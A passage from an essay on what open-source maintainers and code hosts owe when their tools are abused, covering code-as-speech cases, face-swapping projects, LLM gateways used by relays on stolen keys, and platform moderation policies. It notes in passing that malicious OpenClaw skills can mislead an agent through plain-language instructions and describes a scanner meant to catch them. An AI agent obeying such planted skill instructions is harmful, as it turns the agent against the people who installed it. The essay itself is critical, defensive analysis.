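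Courts have since disagreed about how far the protection extends. The Third Circuit reviewed the earlier rulings in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected source code in general and considered its function only when judging whether a restriction was justified. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

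The Third Circuit took a narrower view of First Amendment protection for code. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent, and that anyone claiming protection must show an expressive use. It added that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

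In April 2026 the Third Circuit declined to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court ordered New Jersey to respond by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Edwards says the Third Circuit held that pure code is not protected, but that overstates the ruling. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain how anyone used the files expressively, and it had turned down a chance to amend it.

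Under the Third Circuit's approach, a lecturer who publishes a gateway to show students how account pooling works has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a maintainer who publishes the same code for operators to run. Even the broadest First Amendment ruling would restrict only governments. EFF accepts that GitHub may decide what to host, and people can still criticise a maintainer for publishing something lawful, as they criticise newspapers.

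### Volunteers cannot investigate their users

Other arguments for the position don't depend on any country's constitution. One concerns what maintainers are able to do:

1. To find out whether someone is abusing a program, a maintainer would have to see what that person does with it.
2. Maintainers usually can't see this, and making users report it as a condition of running the program would violate freedom 0.
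3. Even with a report of abuse in hand, an unpaid volunteer has no power to demand evidence and little time to assess it.
4. Nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, so maintainers have no duty to investigate their users.

The conclusion follows, but it rules out only a duty to investigate. Maintainers could still have a duty limited to what a volunteer can manage. A maintainer might read the abuse reports they receive, reject a contribution whose only function is to hide a proxy from the owner of a stolen key, and turn down sponsorship from a relay. None of this requires knowing who the users are, and the last two take minutes. A company such as BerriAI could do much more.

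Defenders can reply that small duties tend to grow. Anyone can send an abuse report, including a competitor or a government that dislikes the program. A volunteer who must act on reports has to investigate whether they are true, which they supposedly didn't have to do. A maintainer who stopped reading messages would also escape the duty, so it would fall hardest on the most conscientious. These are good reasons to limit the duty to what the maintainer can see directly, such as a proposed change to the code, but they don't show that maintainers owe nothing.

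### Anyone can fork the program

Another argument is that restrictions don't work on open-source software:

1. A maintainer can restrict use through the licence or through the code.
2. Criminals ignore licences.
3. Anyone can delete a restriction from the code and publish the result as a fork.
4. So the restriction binds only honest users, who were not the problem.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) supports this view for AI models that anyone can download. It finds that restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore. Some of its authors work for GitHub, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which all have an interest in open release, but the technical point isn't in doubt. The GNU Project lists the ability to remove unwanted code as a benefit of free software. Criminals use this ability too,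 as in the stealth forks of OAI Reverse Proxy.

This argument is weak where it assumes that because anyone can remove a safeguard, everyone who wants to will. Most people run a program as they found it, so defaults affect what they do even if some users fork the code. If a schoolboy wants fake nudes of a classmate and the standard fine-tuning kit rejects her photographs, he has to learn that an unrestricted fork exists, find it and trust a stranger's software on his computer. Some boys would do all that, and others would give up. Gagnon and colleagues, who want licences that contributors can revoke, call the attitude that "the genie cannot be put back in the bottle" defeatist.

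Defenders can answer that only one person has to make the fork before everyone else can download it. If the unrestricted version becomes the popular one, the default has changed for the worse and the original maintainer has lost what influence they had. Takedowns provide some evidence of how often this happens, and the answer probably differs between kinds of abuse. A relay operator earns money from the gateway and will take the trouble to find the right version, so defaults should matter much less to the relay trade than to casual abuse with an image kit.

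### Duties drive lawful maintainers away

The last of these arguments is about consequences:

1. Any program with enough users will have some criminals among them.
2. If their crimes create duties for the maintainer, then publishing something popular becomes a risk.
3. A volunteer has no income from the program to pay for lawyers or insurance.
4. Careful maintainers will therefore stop publishing. Honest users will lose their work, while criminals keep the copies they already have.

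Perens made a version of this argument about warranty disclaimers. He wrote that if authors lost the right to disclaim warranties and were sued over how their programs performed, they would stop contributing free software.

That was a prediction, but there is evidence that legal threats silence programmers. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit found ample evidence that some cryptographers were censoring themselves for fear of harming future licence applications. The statements before the court included one from the law professor Peter Junger, who had held back work for fear of breaking the export rules.

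All of this evidence concerns governments that could refuse a licence or prosecute, so it is weak evidence of what happens when people merely expect a maintainer to behave decently. A software licence settles what users can claim from the author, but a maintainer with no legal liability may still have a moral duty to remove a feature that mainly serves thieves. Nobody can sue over a moral duty, so Perens's prediction doesn't apply to it.

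A defender of this view might respond that moral expectations can also do harm. An unpaid maintainer who receives a hundred angry messages about a stranger's crime may well quit, and a widely shared expectation can become a host's rule or a law. These risks are real, and they are a reason to ask little of volunteers and to ask it politely, but they are a much weaker reason to ask little of a company that earns money from its project.

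### What the position concedes

The position doesn't protect tools made or marketed for crime. Stallman's comparison with the pen applies to "generally useful" things, not to a program sold for undressing women in photographs. Perens leaves it to the criminal law to deal with people who hide malicious functions in a program. EFF's position protects people who "merely" contribute code, but leaves open what they owe if they do more, such as running the service or helping a customer launder money. Courts have their own tests for when such conduct makes an author a participant.

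The position also does not excuse the author of an abusive LoRA adapter, who is the misuser. Marketing can likewise remove this defense from otherwise defensible software. A maintainer who advertised an ordinary gateway as a way to run stolen keys could hardly disclaim responsibility for the thefts. Accepting sponsorship from relays, as CLIProxyAPI has, is a harder case because many relays break a provider's terms without stealing anything.

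Defenders of this view deny that a legitimate tool's author acquires new duties as abuse spreads. If responsibility depends on who committed the crime, the number of criminals makes no difference. They would have to say the same about One API even if nine out of ten installations were relays running on stolen accounts.

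## The view that maintainers owe more once they know and can act

Many people would agree that a thief is to blame for a theft but still think that a maintainer who learns that thieves rely on a feature, and who could remove it in an afternoon, ought to do so. On this view, a maintainer's responsibility depends on what they know, what they control and how difficult a remedy would be.

### The argument applied to a volunteer and a company

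1. Anyone who knows of serious harm to other people, and can reduce it at little cost, ought to do so.
2. Maintainers sometimes learn that people are abusing their program, and how.
3. Maintainers control the program's releases, its documentation and the help they give to users.
4. Some changes to these would reduce the abuse at little cost to the maintainer or to lawful users.
5. A maintainer in that position therefore ought to make those changes. The worse the harm and the cheaper the remedy, the stronger the duty.

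Few people reject premise 1. A hardware shop can sell crowbars to strangers without asking questions, but the owner shouldn't sell one to a man who has just said which house he plans to break into. Most of the disagreement is about how often maintainers know enough and whether the easy remedies work.

A maintainer can know that abuse is possible, that it has happened, or which feature the abusers used. The developers of Faceswap, an open-source program that puts one person's face on another in a video, write that they are troubled that people can use it unethically. A version of their statement in a Packt book, *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, says that people have done so. The possibility of abuse, which exists for cameras and web browsers too, obliges a developer to very little. Actual abuse is a reason to look for a remedy, and knowing which feature the abusers used helps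 the maintainer find one.

Suppose a volunteer who maintains a fine-tuning kit receives an error report whose file names show that the sender is making nudes of a colleague. The volunteer can't stop the program on the sender's computer, but can refuse to fix the error and ban the sender from the project's forum, which takes a minute. The argument requires the volunteer to do both, but not to search years of old reports for similar cases, because premise 1 covers only remedies that take little effort.

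A company that sells support for a gateway can do more than a volunteer maintainer. If a paying customer asks for help hiding hundreds of resold accounts from a provider, the staff know the customer's name and can end the contract. A company like BerriAI, which already has a contact for security incidents, could add one for abuse reports at little expense. But it can't see what strangers do with free copies any better than a volunteer can, so under this argument it has no duty to monitor them.

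Supporters can answer the objection that a maintainer could escape the duty by not reading messages. They can argue that a maintainer is responsible for what they would learn by running the project in the ordinary way, so avoiding bug reports in order not to know is no excuse.

### What the developers of a deepfake project thought they could do

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people from an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. Some wrote the code, others helped users or moderated the forums, and some used the software as a hobby or for work. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Most interviews were calls lasting 30 to 90 minutes, and the researchers also watched discussions in the project's chat rooms and on GitHub.

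The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics. Its chat server banned anyone who even discussed sexual content. Developers of other deepfake projects probably worry less about abuse. The 11 interviews show how people who wanted to prevent abuse concluded that they could do little about it, but they can't show how common any opinion is.

The project's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), was a large part of the reason. It requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. One leader said that users were free to run the software and "we can't do anything about that". A contributor summed up the GPL as "no takesies-backsies". Widder and colleagues agree that changing the licence would need the consent of many anonymous past contributors, but point out that the leader who complained of having no control had helped choose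 the licence.

The interviewees also let the licence guide decisions it doesn't govern. The leaders had discussed a filter to reject pornographic images and a watermark to identify the results as fake, both of which the GPL permits. They decided against restrictions because anyone could delete them, and because they feared that users would move to a fork without the project's rules. Other participants felt that forcing restrictions on people would invade their computers.

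Several interviewees described the software as a neutral tool. One said nobody blames the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive picture, and others compared the software to Photoshop. They also thought deepfakes were inevitable. A leader believed someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that without it, that person would have used another program.

One participant disagreed that a filter would be pointless. He said that people who want to make abusive pornography care about the result, not how the software works, so a restriction would stop many of them, though not the good programmers. Widder and colleagues similarly argue that a tool's design makes some uses easier and others harder. If that's right, developers who make a program easier to use are also partly responsible for what it becomes easy to do.

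The project did refuse to help people who wanted to make pornography, which one leader called the best it could do. Another leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash logs and tried not to look, because the logs helped him fix the program. He conceded, "you could argue that I should ban people as soon as I see" such uses. The argument above supports a ban, because he knew about the use and would have lost little beyond a few useful logs, although abusers would soon have learned not to send any.

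Outside pressure explains some of the project's good conduct. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub had required a login to view it until the leaders adopted a code of conduct. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about a misuse he disagreed with, but that it would bother him if the misuse went viral with the project's name attached.

Widder and colleagues explain why open source deals well with some harms and badly with others. Anyone can read the code, so a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency on users' computers is likely to be found. But reading the code doesn't reveal what people do with a program that works as intended. In a talk answering the developers in the study, Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer who campaigns for ethical licences, asks whether their justifications are "comforting fictions" that separate them from the effects of their work.

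### What maintainers can do, from warnings to archiving

The lightest measure is a written warning. Faceswap's statement rules out pornography, changing faces without consent and hiding that the software was used. Such a warning doesn't burden lawful users, but abusers can ignore it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a critique of technical measures against fake sexual images, objects that Faceswap has no real technical barrier to enforce its "zero-tolerance" policy. Some warnings are also hard to take seriously. The page for *roop unleashed*, another face-swapping program, advertises "Uncensored Deepfakes" and then asks users to get consent.

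*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined research papers on AI agents for hacking. It found that 57% of the papers recognised that the work had harmful uses as well as lawful ones, but only 15% reported a countermeasure, or 33% if general advice to defenders counts.

A written policy becomes more useful when moderators enforce it by refusing support. The project that Widder and colleagues studied did this, even though it also denied help to lawful users, such as adults making pornography with full consent. One leader said a request might concern the user's wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and he wouldn't spend time finding out which. An abuser can look for help elsewhere, and the leaders complained that a rival project's GitHub page linked to a pornography site whose forums gave technical support. Refusing help therefore works best against people who lack the skill or patience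 to look further.

Safer defaults affect everyone who installs a program. The developers of Roop, which needs only one picture of a face, said they had taken measures against nudity. Deep Live Cam, which swaps faces during live video, checks for nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. FaceFusion also analyses the video and stops if it finds sexual material.

These checks hinder artists who work with nudes, and a documentary maker who wants to disguise a witness in war footage. They also can't tell whether the person shown has agreed, so a nudity check can block a couple's private film but allow a fake video call in which a fraudster uses an executive's face. The checks are also easy to remove. roop unleashed, whose developers credit roop among the projects they borrowed from, offers much the same function and advertises its lack of censorship.

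Agent frameworks can require a person to approve each risky step. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) support requiring authorisation for dangerous operations in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They say it helps honest operators avoid accidents but does not stop criminals, who can simply approve the attack.

Some maintainers can check what users share with one another. OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent, has a marketplace called ClawHub for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend the agent. In early 2026, VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported hundreds of malicious skills, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials, so carelessness was a problem too.

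OpenClaw now sends every new skill to VirusTotal. The service first checks whether it has already analysed an identical package. If not, a language model reads the whole package and describes what the code does, such as downloading other programs or reading sensitive data. ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes.

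False alarms hurt lawful publishers, who can report them by email. OpenClaw's developers say the scan is "not a silver bullet", since a skill can mislead the agent in ordinary language that matches no known malware. The scan also looks mainly for harm to the person who installs the skill. A skill that helps its owner defraud somebody else might do nothing suspicious on the owner's computer. OpenClaw can scan skills because it runs the marketplace, but most maintainers don't run anything comparable.

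A maintainer can also decline to build or release something. InsightFace, the project behind the face-swapping model in Deep-Live-Cam, decided on ethical grounds not to release higher-resolution versions of the model, which also means some loss of quality for lawful film-makers. FaceFusion's developers, who block sexual material for ethical reasons, then added an option that gets around the resolution limit. Still, replacing a missing feature is harder than deleting a filter, because somebody has to build the feature.

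Gated release means giving software only to people the maintainer has approved. Happe and colleagues argue that if a tool helps attackers significantly more than it helps defenders, the principle of doing no harm would require its makers to withhold it from the public. Gated release conflicts with security researchers' tradition of publishing their tools, and it hurts students and independent researchers, who find it hardest to prove that they are trustworthy.

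Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 after saying that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The model runs on a company's servers, so the company can withdraw access later. But a maintainer who sends code to approved applicants can't recall it, and one leak is enough to make it available to people who weren't approved.

Restrictive licences have attracted the most debate. Ehmke's Hippocratic License forbids uses that violate human rights. Responsible-AI licences forbid uses such as harassment or breaking the law. Developers apply them mostly to models, including the image model Stable Diffusion. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023.

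*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Hugging Face, found that 12.1% of licensed models had responsible-AI licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. Nearly half of the 308 licences that people created with the researchers' online licence generator restricted source code, so some programmers want these terms for programs as well.

Honest users have to work out whether these licences allow their use, while criminals ignore the terms. McDuff and colleagues, who favour the licences, say that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking" and that small teams may struggle to find out how people use their work. The licences probably help maintainers mainly by making a refusal or a complaint easier to justify.

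Most such licences fix their terms at release, before anyone knows how people will abuse the software. The revocable licences that Gagnon and colleagues propose would also let contributors add restrictions later, when they learn of misuse. Any new restriction would have to be clear, so a ban on "evil purposes" would not qualify. In their example, users get 30 days to comply. The proposal fits the idea that duties grow with knowledge.

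The strongest measure here is archiving a project, which ends work on it but leaves its code available. Roop's author archived the project after a developer with write access added a problematic video to the documentation in the summer of 2023, while the author was taking a break. Nobody noticed the video for two weeks. The author concluded that they had neither the interest nor the time to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

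Roop had about 30,500 stars and 6,900 forks in a listing by Ecosyste.ms. Archiving it ended updates for lawful users, but its notice says people can still run it. Deep-Live-Cam began as a fork of roop and has its own check on images, while roop unleashed, which had reached version 2.7 by August 2023, is advertised as having no censorship. Archiving was a reasonable choice for a maintainer who no longer wanted the work, but it did little to reduce abuse because it left the choice of safeguards to whoever continued the code.

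### A gateway, feature by feature

Maintainers can apply these measures to individual features of a program. For example, if the maintainers of a gateway learn that many relay services run it, they can consider what lawful operators would lose without each feature.

Relays depend on routing between providers, but so does a hospital whose staff need another model when one provider is down. The program would no longer be a gateway without routing, so the maintainers should keep it.

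Maintainers should keep spending limits and turn them on by default, because removing them would do more harm than good. Relays use the limits to manage prepaid balances, and Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that tools for monitoring quotas can help criminals run hundreds of compromised or rotated accounts. But a university needs limits to stop one student from using up a department's budget overnight. Limits also protect victims, since the owner of a stolen key with a $200 monthly limit can lose at most $200 that month, not the $25,000 in the case Okta described.

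Pooling personal subscriptions is different because lawful operators have little need for it. A company may need to spread its requests over several keys bought for business use, but the gateway can do this without using personal subscriptions. Someone who wants to use their own subscription in another program needs to connect only one account. If the maintainers kept these two functions and removed the pool, the change would mainly affect relays and people who split a subscription with friends, often against the provider's terms. Maintainers who know that relays rely on the pool therefore have a good reason to remove it.

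Concealment of the end user needs more care, because a hospital or a law firm has good reason to want a gateway that withholds the names of the people who send requests. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recalls that in the debates over encrypted messaging and Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, security researchers overwhelmingly supported developing such tools because the functions that criminals misuse also protect dissidents, journalists and victims. A gateway could send the provider a random code for each user, so that the provider could act against one abusive user without learning anybody's name.

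A feature that disguises resold traffic, so that a hundred customers look like one ordinary subscriber, has a much weaker defence. The hospital has no reason to mislead the provider about how many people it serves, so it wouldn't miss the feature. A researcher studying how providers detect resale might miss it, but could write a test program instead. The maintainers should decline the feature if somebody proposes it and remove it if it is already there.

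Relay operators could restore either feature in a fork, and some would, but they would then have to maintain it themselves. That could be a lot of work if providers keep changing how they detect pooled accounts. It is unknown how much abuse removing the features would prevent. Widder and colleagues suggest that researchers study how durable technical restrictions are.

### Objections and replies

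The first objection is that these measures burden volunteers. It is strongest against filters, which need testing and updates and generate complaints when they go wrong. But several of the measures save work. A maintainer who drops subscription pooling has less code to look after, and one who refuses to help abusers answers fewer questions. It is reasonable to expect volunteers to do these things before anything that adds to their workload.

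Critics also say that maintainers draw arbitrary lines. Deep-Live-Cam's developers put war footage in the same category as nudity, and Faceswap's statement forbids "questionable" purposes, which could mean almost anything. Lines can indeed be arbitrary, especially when they follow a maintainer's tastes. A better test is what lawful operators would lose, though people will still disagree about close cases. Lawful users with the skill to change the program can also fork it, so a mistaken safeguard does them less harm, although abusers can do the same, which makes safeguards weaker.

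The remaining objection, that a project with restrictions stops being open source, is true only of restrictive licences. Losing open-source status can harm a project. A moderator in the study by Widder and colleagues thought it would "kill the project", since it would receive less free help and fewer ideas. Without changing the licence, a maintainer can refuse support, set limits by default, decline to write a pooling feature or archive the project, and everyone who has a copy remains free to run it for any purpose.

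## The view that hosts should act as gatekeepers

Thousands of people maintain the tools that abusers use, but a few websites distribute most open-source code and open AI models. Some people therefore think the companies behind those websites should act against abuse that volunteer maintainers can't stop. A host can remove a project for every visitor at once, it receives complaints about many projects, and its account holders have agreed to its rules. They hold that a host is responsible for how easily strangers can find and download a tool, even if it had no part in writing the code.

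A large host's size makes it an effective gatekeeper but also makes gatekeeping hard. GitHub reports more than 150 million developers and 518 million projects, so one rule change there can affect more software than any maintainer will, but no staff could read it all. Other hosts have far fewer employees. Gorwa and Veale write that Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten in 2023, when it appeared to host tens of thousands of models.

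### Which video models dominate sexual content

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025; since revised) provides the most detailed evidence for this view. It covers open-weight video generators, models whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer such as Alibaba releases a model, a host distributes it, other people fine-tune it and upload their versions, and app makers build services on those. Because there are few developers and hosts but very many people further along the chain, the researchers expect safeguards to be most effective at those first two stages.

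To choose models, they searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and found ten model families. They then reviewed more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could measure how people used these models. They kept six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models to get around its moderation.

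On Reddit, they counted search results for each model's name in three general forums about AI images and video and in three sexual ones. On Civitai and the archive, they searched for models with the filter for sexual content off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. They found sexual videos on Civitai by searching for three explicit terms. For each count, they divided a model family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family is overrepresented in the sexual material.

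| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the sexual results on Reddit, 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, and 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. Stable Video Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, had a slightly larger share on Reddit, at 46%. Kamachee and colleagues describe all four families in the table as disproportionately used for sexual content. The data support this well only for Wan 2.x, the one family with a ratio above 1 in every count. Even its ratio for videos means little, because Wan 2.x also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video were above 1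 in one count out of three. The data better support the simpler claim that a couple of families account for most of the sexual material.

The counts also include a lot of material that isn't abusive, such as videos of invented people and videos that adults made of themselves. The researchers used sexual content in general as a proxy for content made without consent, because searching for actual abuse would have raised legal and ethical problems. They considered whether cartoon-style material might distort the results and saw no sign that people used any of these models disproportionately for it. They acknowledge that they covered only English-language platforms. They also counted search results rather than videos, so a Reddit post complaining that Wan is bad at nudity would count towards Wan's total.

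The method has another weakness that matters more for the argument about hosts. It counted only places with sexual material, so it left out Tensor.art, a model host that moderates such content. The study therefore couldn't compare hosts that moderate with hosts that don't, which it would have to do to show that moderation reduces abuse.

### Why an unmoderated host might make abuse worse

Kamachee and colleagues' conclusion about hosts therefore depends more on reasoning than on the counts. Much of the abuse involves versions of a model fine-tuned for sexual content, which people get from hosts. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on its site in 2024. Abuse of image models followed the same course from 2022, so hosts can now predict how people will use similar versions of video models. The researchers hold that hosts which don't look for and remove models designed for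 abuse foreseeably amplify the harm.

This is convincing for an adapter whose page names a real woman and advertises nudity, but less convincing where a host would have to guess what a model is for. In May 2026 the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people often associate with abusive models and found over 29,000 models. The terms include "realistic" and "girl", which could also describe many harmless models, and the researchers accept that a term in a name is not a clear sign of abuse.

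Supporters of this view also respond to the objection that hosts can do nothing useful once a model has been released. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the material. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so even a small obstacle might stop some of them. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, whereas a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. The piracy research is some evidence that obstacles work, but not of how well they would work against deepfakes.

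Developers may have as much influence as hosts. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the data it used to train version 2 of its image model, Stable Diffusion. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models tagged as sexual that were built on version 2, compared with 37,075 built on version 1. However, the ratio of sexual to other models fell only from 0.49 to 0.20, so most of the drop came from people building far fewer models of any kind on version 2. Users had complained that version 2 was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and the researchers say that other differences between the versions may have contributed to the drop.

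Some abuse never passes through a host of open models. In January 2026, people used Grok to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so no rule on GitHub or Hugging Face would have prevented this.

### How a host can judge a tool

A host can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a program or model is harder to judge because the harm depends on what somebody does with it later. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could consider: what the uploader intends, what people have done with the tool, and what they could do with it. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

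These standards give different answers for One API, the gateway that many relay services run. Its documentation describes an ordinary program, so a host that considers intent would leave it up. A host that considers actual use would need evidence about installations it can't see. A host that considers possible uses would have to remove every gateway, including those that companies use to manage their own staff's access.

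Intent is the easiest to assess, since hosts can read the uploader's description, but uploaders can hide their intent. Gorwa and Veale point out that Civitai sent images from certain models to a human reviewer only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person or a minor, which someone making illegal material would be unlikely to do.

Gorwa and Veale also note that hosts generally prefer milder measures to removal when a tool might have good uses. A host can stop visitors from trying a model in the browser, require a login, or keep a project off its lists of popular items. Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading. Since nobody verified those details, Gorwa and Veale suggest the step might be "friction theatre". Such measures probably deter curious visitors more than anyone planning to use a model repeatedly.

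### How GitHub's rules developed

In March 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. The code used four flaws, together called ProxyLogon, that hacking groups were already exploiting. Security researchers normally publish such demonstrations after the vendor has issued a fix, and many objected to the removal. Their objections were sharper because Microsoft owns GitHub.

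Gorwa and Veale recount that GitHub then drafted a policy to remove malware tools "in support of ongoing and active attacks". After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower policy aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware during an attack. GitHub can respond by disrupting automated downloads while still letting people download the code by hand. The narrower policy wouldn't cover code that attackers only read and copied.

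Sexual deepfakes raised the issue again in 2019, when GitHub used its rule against obscene content to remove copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs. It kept Faceswap. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, published in April 2024, set out a rule that would ban projects for making non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation with synthetic media. It cited that year's elections and several prominent cases of fake sexual images. GitHub modeled the rule on its malware policy because that policy allows dual-use code shared for research.

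GitHub gave users 30 days to comment in a public discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One asked whether the rule would cover Stable Diffusion and the LoRA adapters that people train for it. Staff replied that it would affect only tools made for abuse or encouraging it, not general-purpose ones. The user had already pointed out that exempting general-purpose tools might make the rule largely ineffective, because people use them to make deepfakes. Another user, who thought programs for cheating in online games only did harm, asked why GitHub had refused to remove them and received no real explanation.

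In that discussion, GitHub staff summarised the malware policy by saying that GitHub does not allow projects "that are being used for active attacks". This summary is much broader than the policy. Taken literally, it would cover many established security programs, as well as HexStrike, which Google's researchers found a group using against a Japanese company.

The 2024 rule took effect after the comment period, and in 2025 GitHub proposed moving it into a separate policy with a wider scope. GitHub now forbids any project intended for making certain content with language models or other synthetic media tools. It also forbids projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such use. The banned content is:

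- sexual material involving minors
- violent extremist propaganda
- sexually explicit media of people without their consent

The list no longer includes disinformation, but GitHub separately bans posting manipulated media that is likely to mislead people and harm the public interest.

To decide whether a project breaks its rule on synthetic media tools, GitHub considers how the project is configured and marketed, its documentation and links, and the kind of support its maintainers give. Maintainers control most of these things, so one who refuses to help abusers and doesn't link to their forums is unlikely to be found in violation, even if many strangers abuse the program. A project like roop unleashed, which advertises its lack of censorship, is harder to judge. GitHub staff said that research on uncensored models was welcome, so the word "uncensored" probably isn't enough on its own to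 break the rule.

The policy doesn't cover fraud or the resale of model access, so GitHub would need to rely on another rule to remove a gateway built for pooling accounts.

### Hugging Face, Civitai and GitLab

Hugging Face's first terms, in 2021, included very little about what people could upload. The company wrote a fuller policy after the dispute over Yannic Kilcher's model and revised it in June 2023 to take account of a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. By August 2023 the policy restricted sexual content used or created for harassment or without the consent of those shown. It also restricted proxies "primarily designed to bypass restrictions imposed by the original service provider". A relay that gets around Anthropic's regional restrictions would fit that description, and a tool made for pooling accounts might, but a company's ordinary gateway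 would not.

Hugging Face also enforces the licences that uploaders attach. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, saying that the licence of software underlying the model banned political use. Gorwa and Veale object that such satire is legitimate in many countries and that it was unclear whether officials had pressed for the removal. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar projects in 2021, and many of those remained available in Europe.

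Civitai began with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied the terms of service from a standard template and that none of them were lawyers. In mid-2023 it banned sexual images of real people but kept hosting adapters that imitated them. A user could download an adapter, combine it with a pornographic model at home and make the sexual images that Civitai had banned. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, it banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses.

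Civitai's current rule is easier to apply than GitHub's because it depends on what a model depicts, while GitHub's requires a judgment about purpose. A Civitai moderator doesn't have to decide whether an adapter of an actress is for fan art or pornography, but fan artists lose the adapter too. GitHub would find such a rule difficult to copy because a face-swapping program isn't made to depict anyone in particular.

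Unlike the others, GitLab publishes the software behind its hosting site. A group that expects to break every host's rules can run its own copy on a rented server, and then only the company that rents out the server can remove the project.

### What happened to DeepFaceLab

DeepFaceLab, a program for swapping faces in video, shows how GitHub handles a suspected violation. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, complained publicly that the project's page linked to the largest site for sexual deepfakes in the United States.

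Anyone can report a project through GitHub's abuse and spam form. In this case, GitHub said it had contacted the developer proactively about the new rule. Its staff had looked at the project's context and objected to the links, not the face-swapping code. The developer, who uses the name iperov, wrote in the public discussion that GitHub would remove the project in three days, and said the project had no direct links to intimate content.

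A GitHub staff member replied that the company wanted the project to stay public with a few changes and offered more time. In a private support ticket, the trust and safety team told iperov to remove links to the deepfake site. He objected that the links led only to the site's forum and predicted that GitHub would ask for more later, because he thought the wording could cover even Photoshop. He also said he would give a new face-replacement method only to paying customers.

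GitHub's request seems reasonable. The links helped people reach a site that distributed abuse, and removing them did not hinder anyone studying the code. But removing them probably did little to reduce abuse, because the software would work as before.

If GitHub restricts a project, its owner can appeal, and GitHub may reinstate the project if the owner refutes the complaint or fixes the problem. The public could follow this case because iperov discussed it on the page where GitHub was taking comments. GitHub publishes valid copyright notices in full, along with government requests that lead it to block content under local law. For ordinary abuse complaints, it publishes totals.

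### What the transparency figures show

In 2025, the last full year for which GitHub has published figures, it processed 2,661 copyright notices affecting 47,228 projects, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. That was 52% more projects than in 2024. August and November accounted for nearly half of the 2025 total, probably because a few notices targeted projects with many forks.

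Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a takedown notice against four files in a program that unlocks paid features of a gaming app. GitHub applied the notice to every fork, which affected more than twice as many projects as all the notices of 2025 combined. The original project stayed online without the four files. This is strong evidence that a host can act on many copies at once, at least when they remain connected to the original as forks.

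GitHub also received 645 claims in 2025 that a project broke copy protection. Lawyers and engineers review these claims, and if they can't tell whether one is valid, they leave the project up. GitHub adopted this policy after it mistakenly removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in 2020 at the request of the American recording industry's trade body. After a public outcry and legal advice, GitHub restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers.

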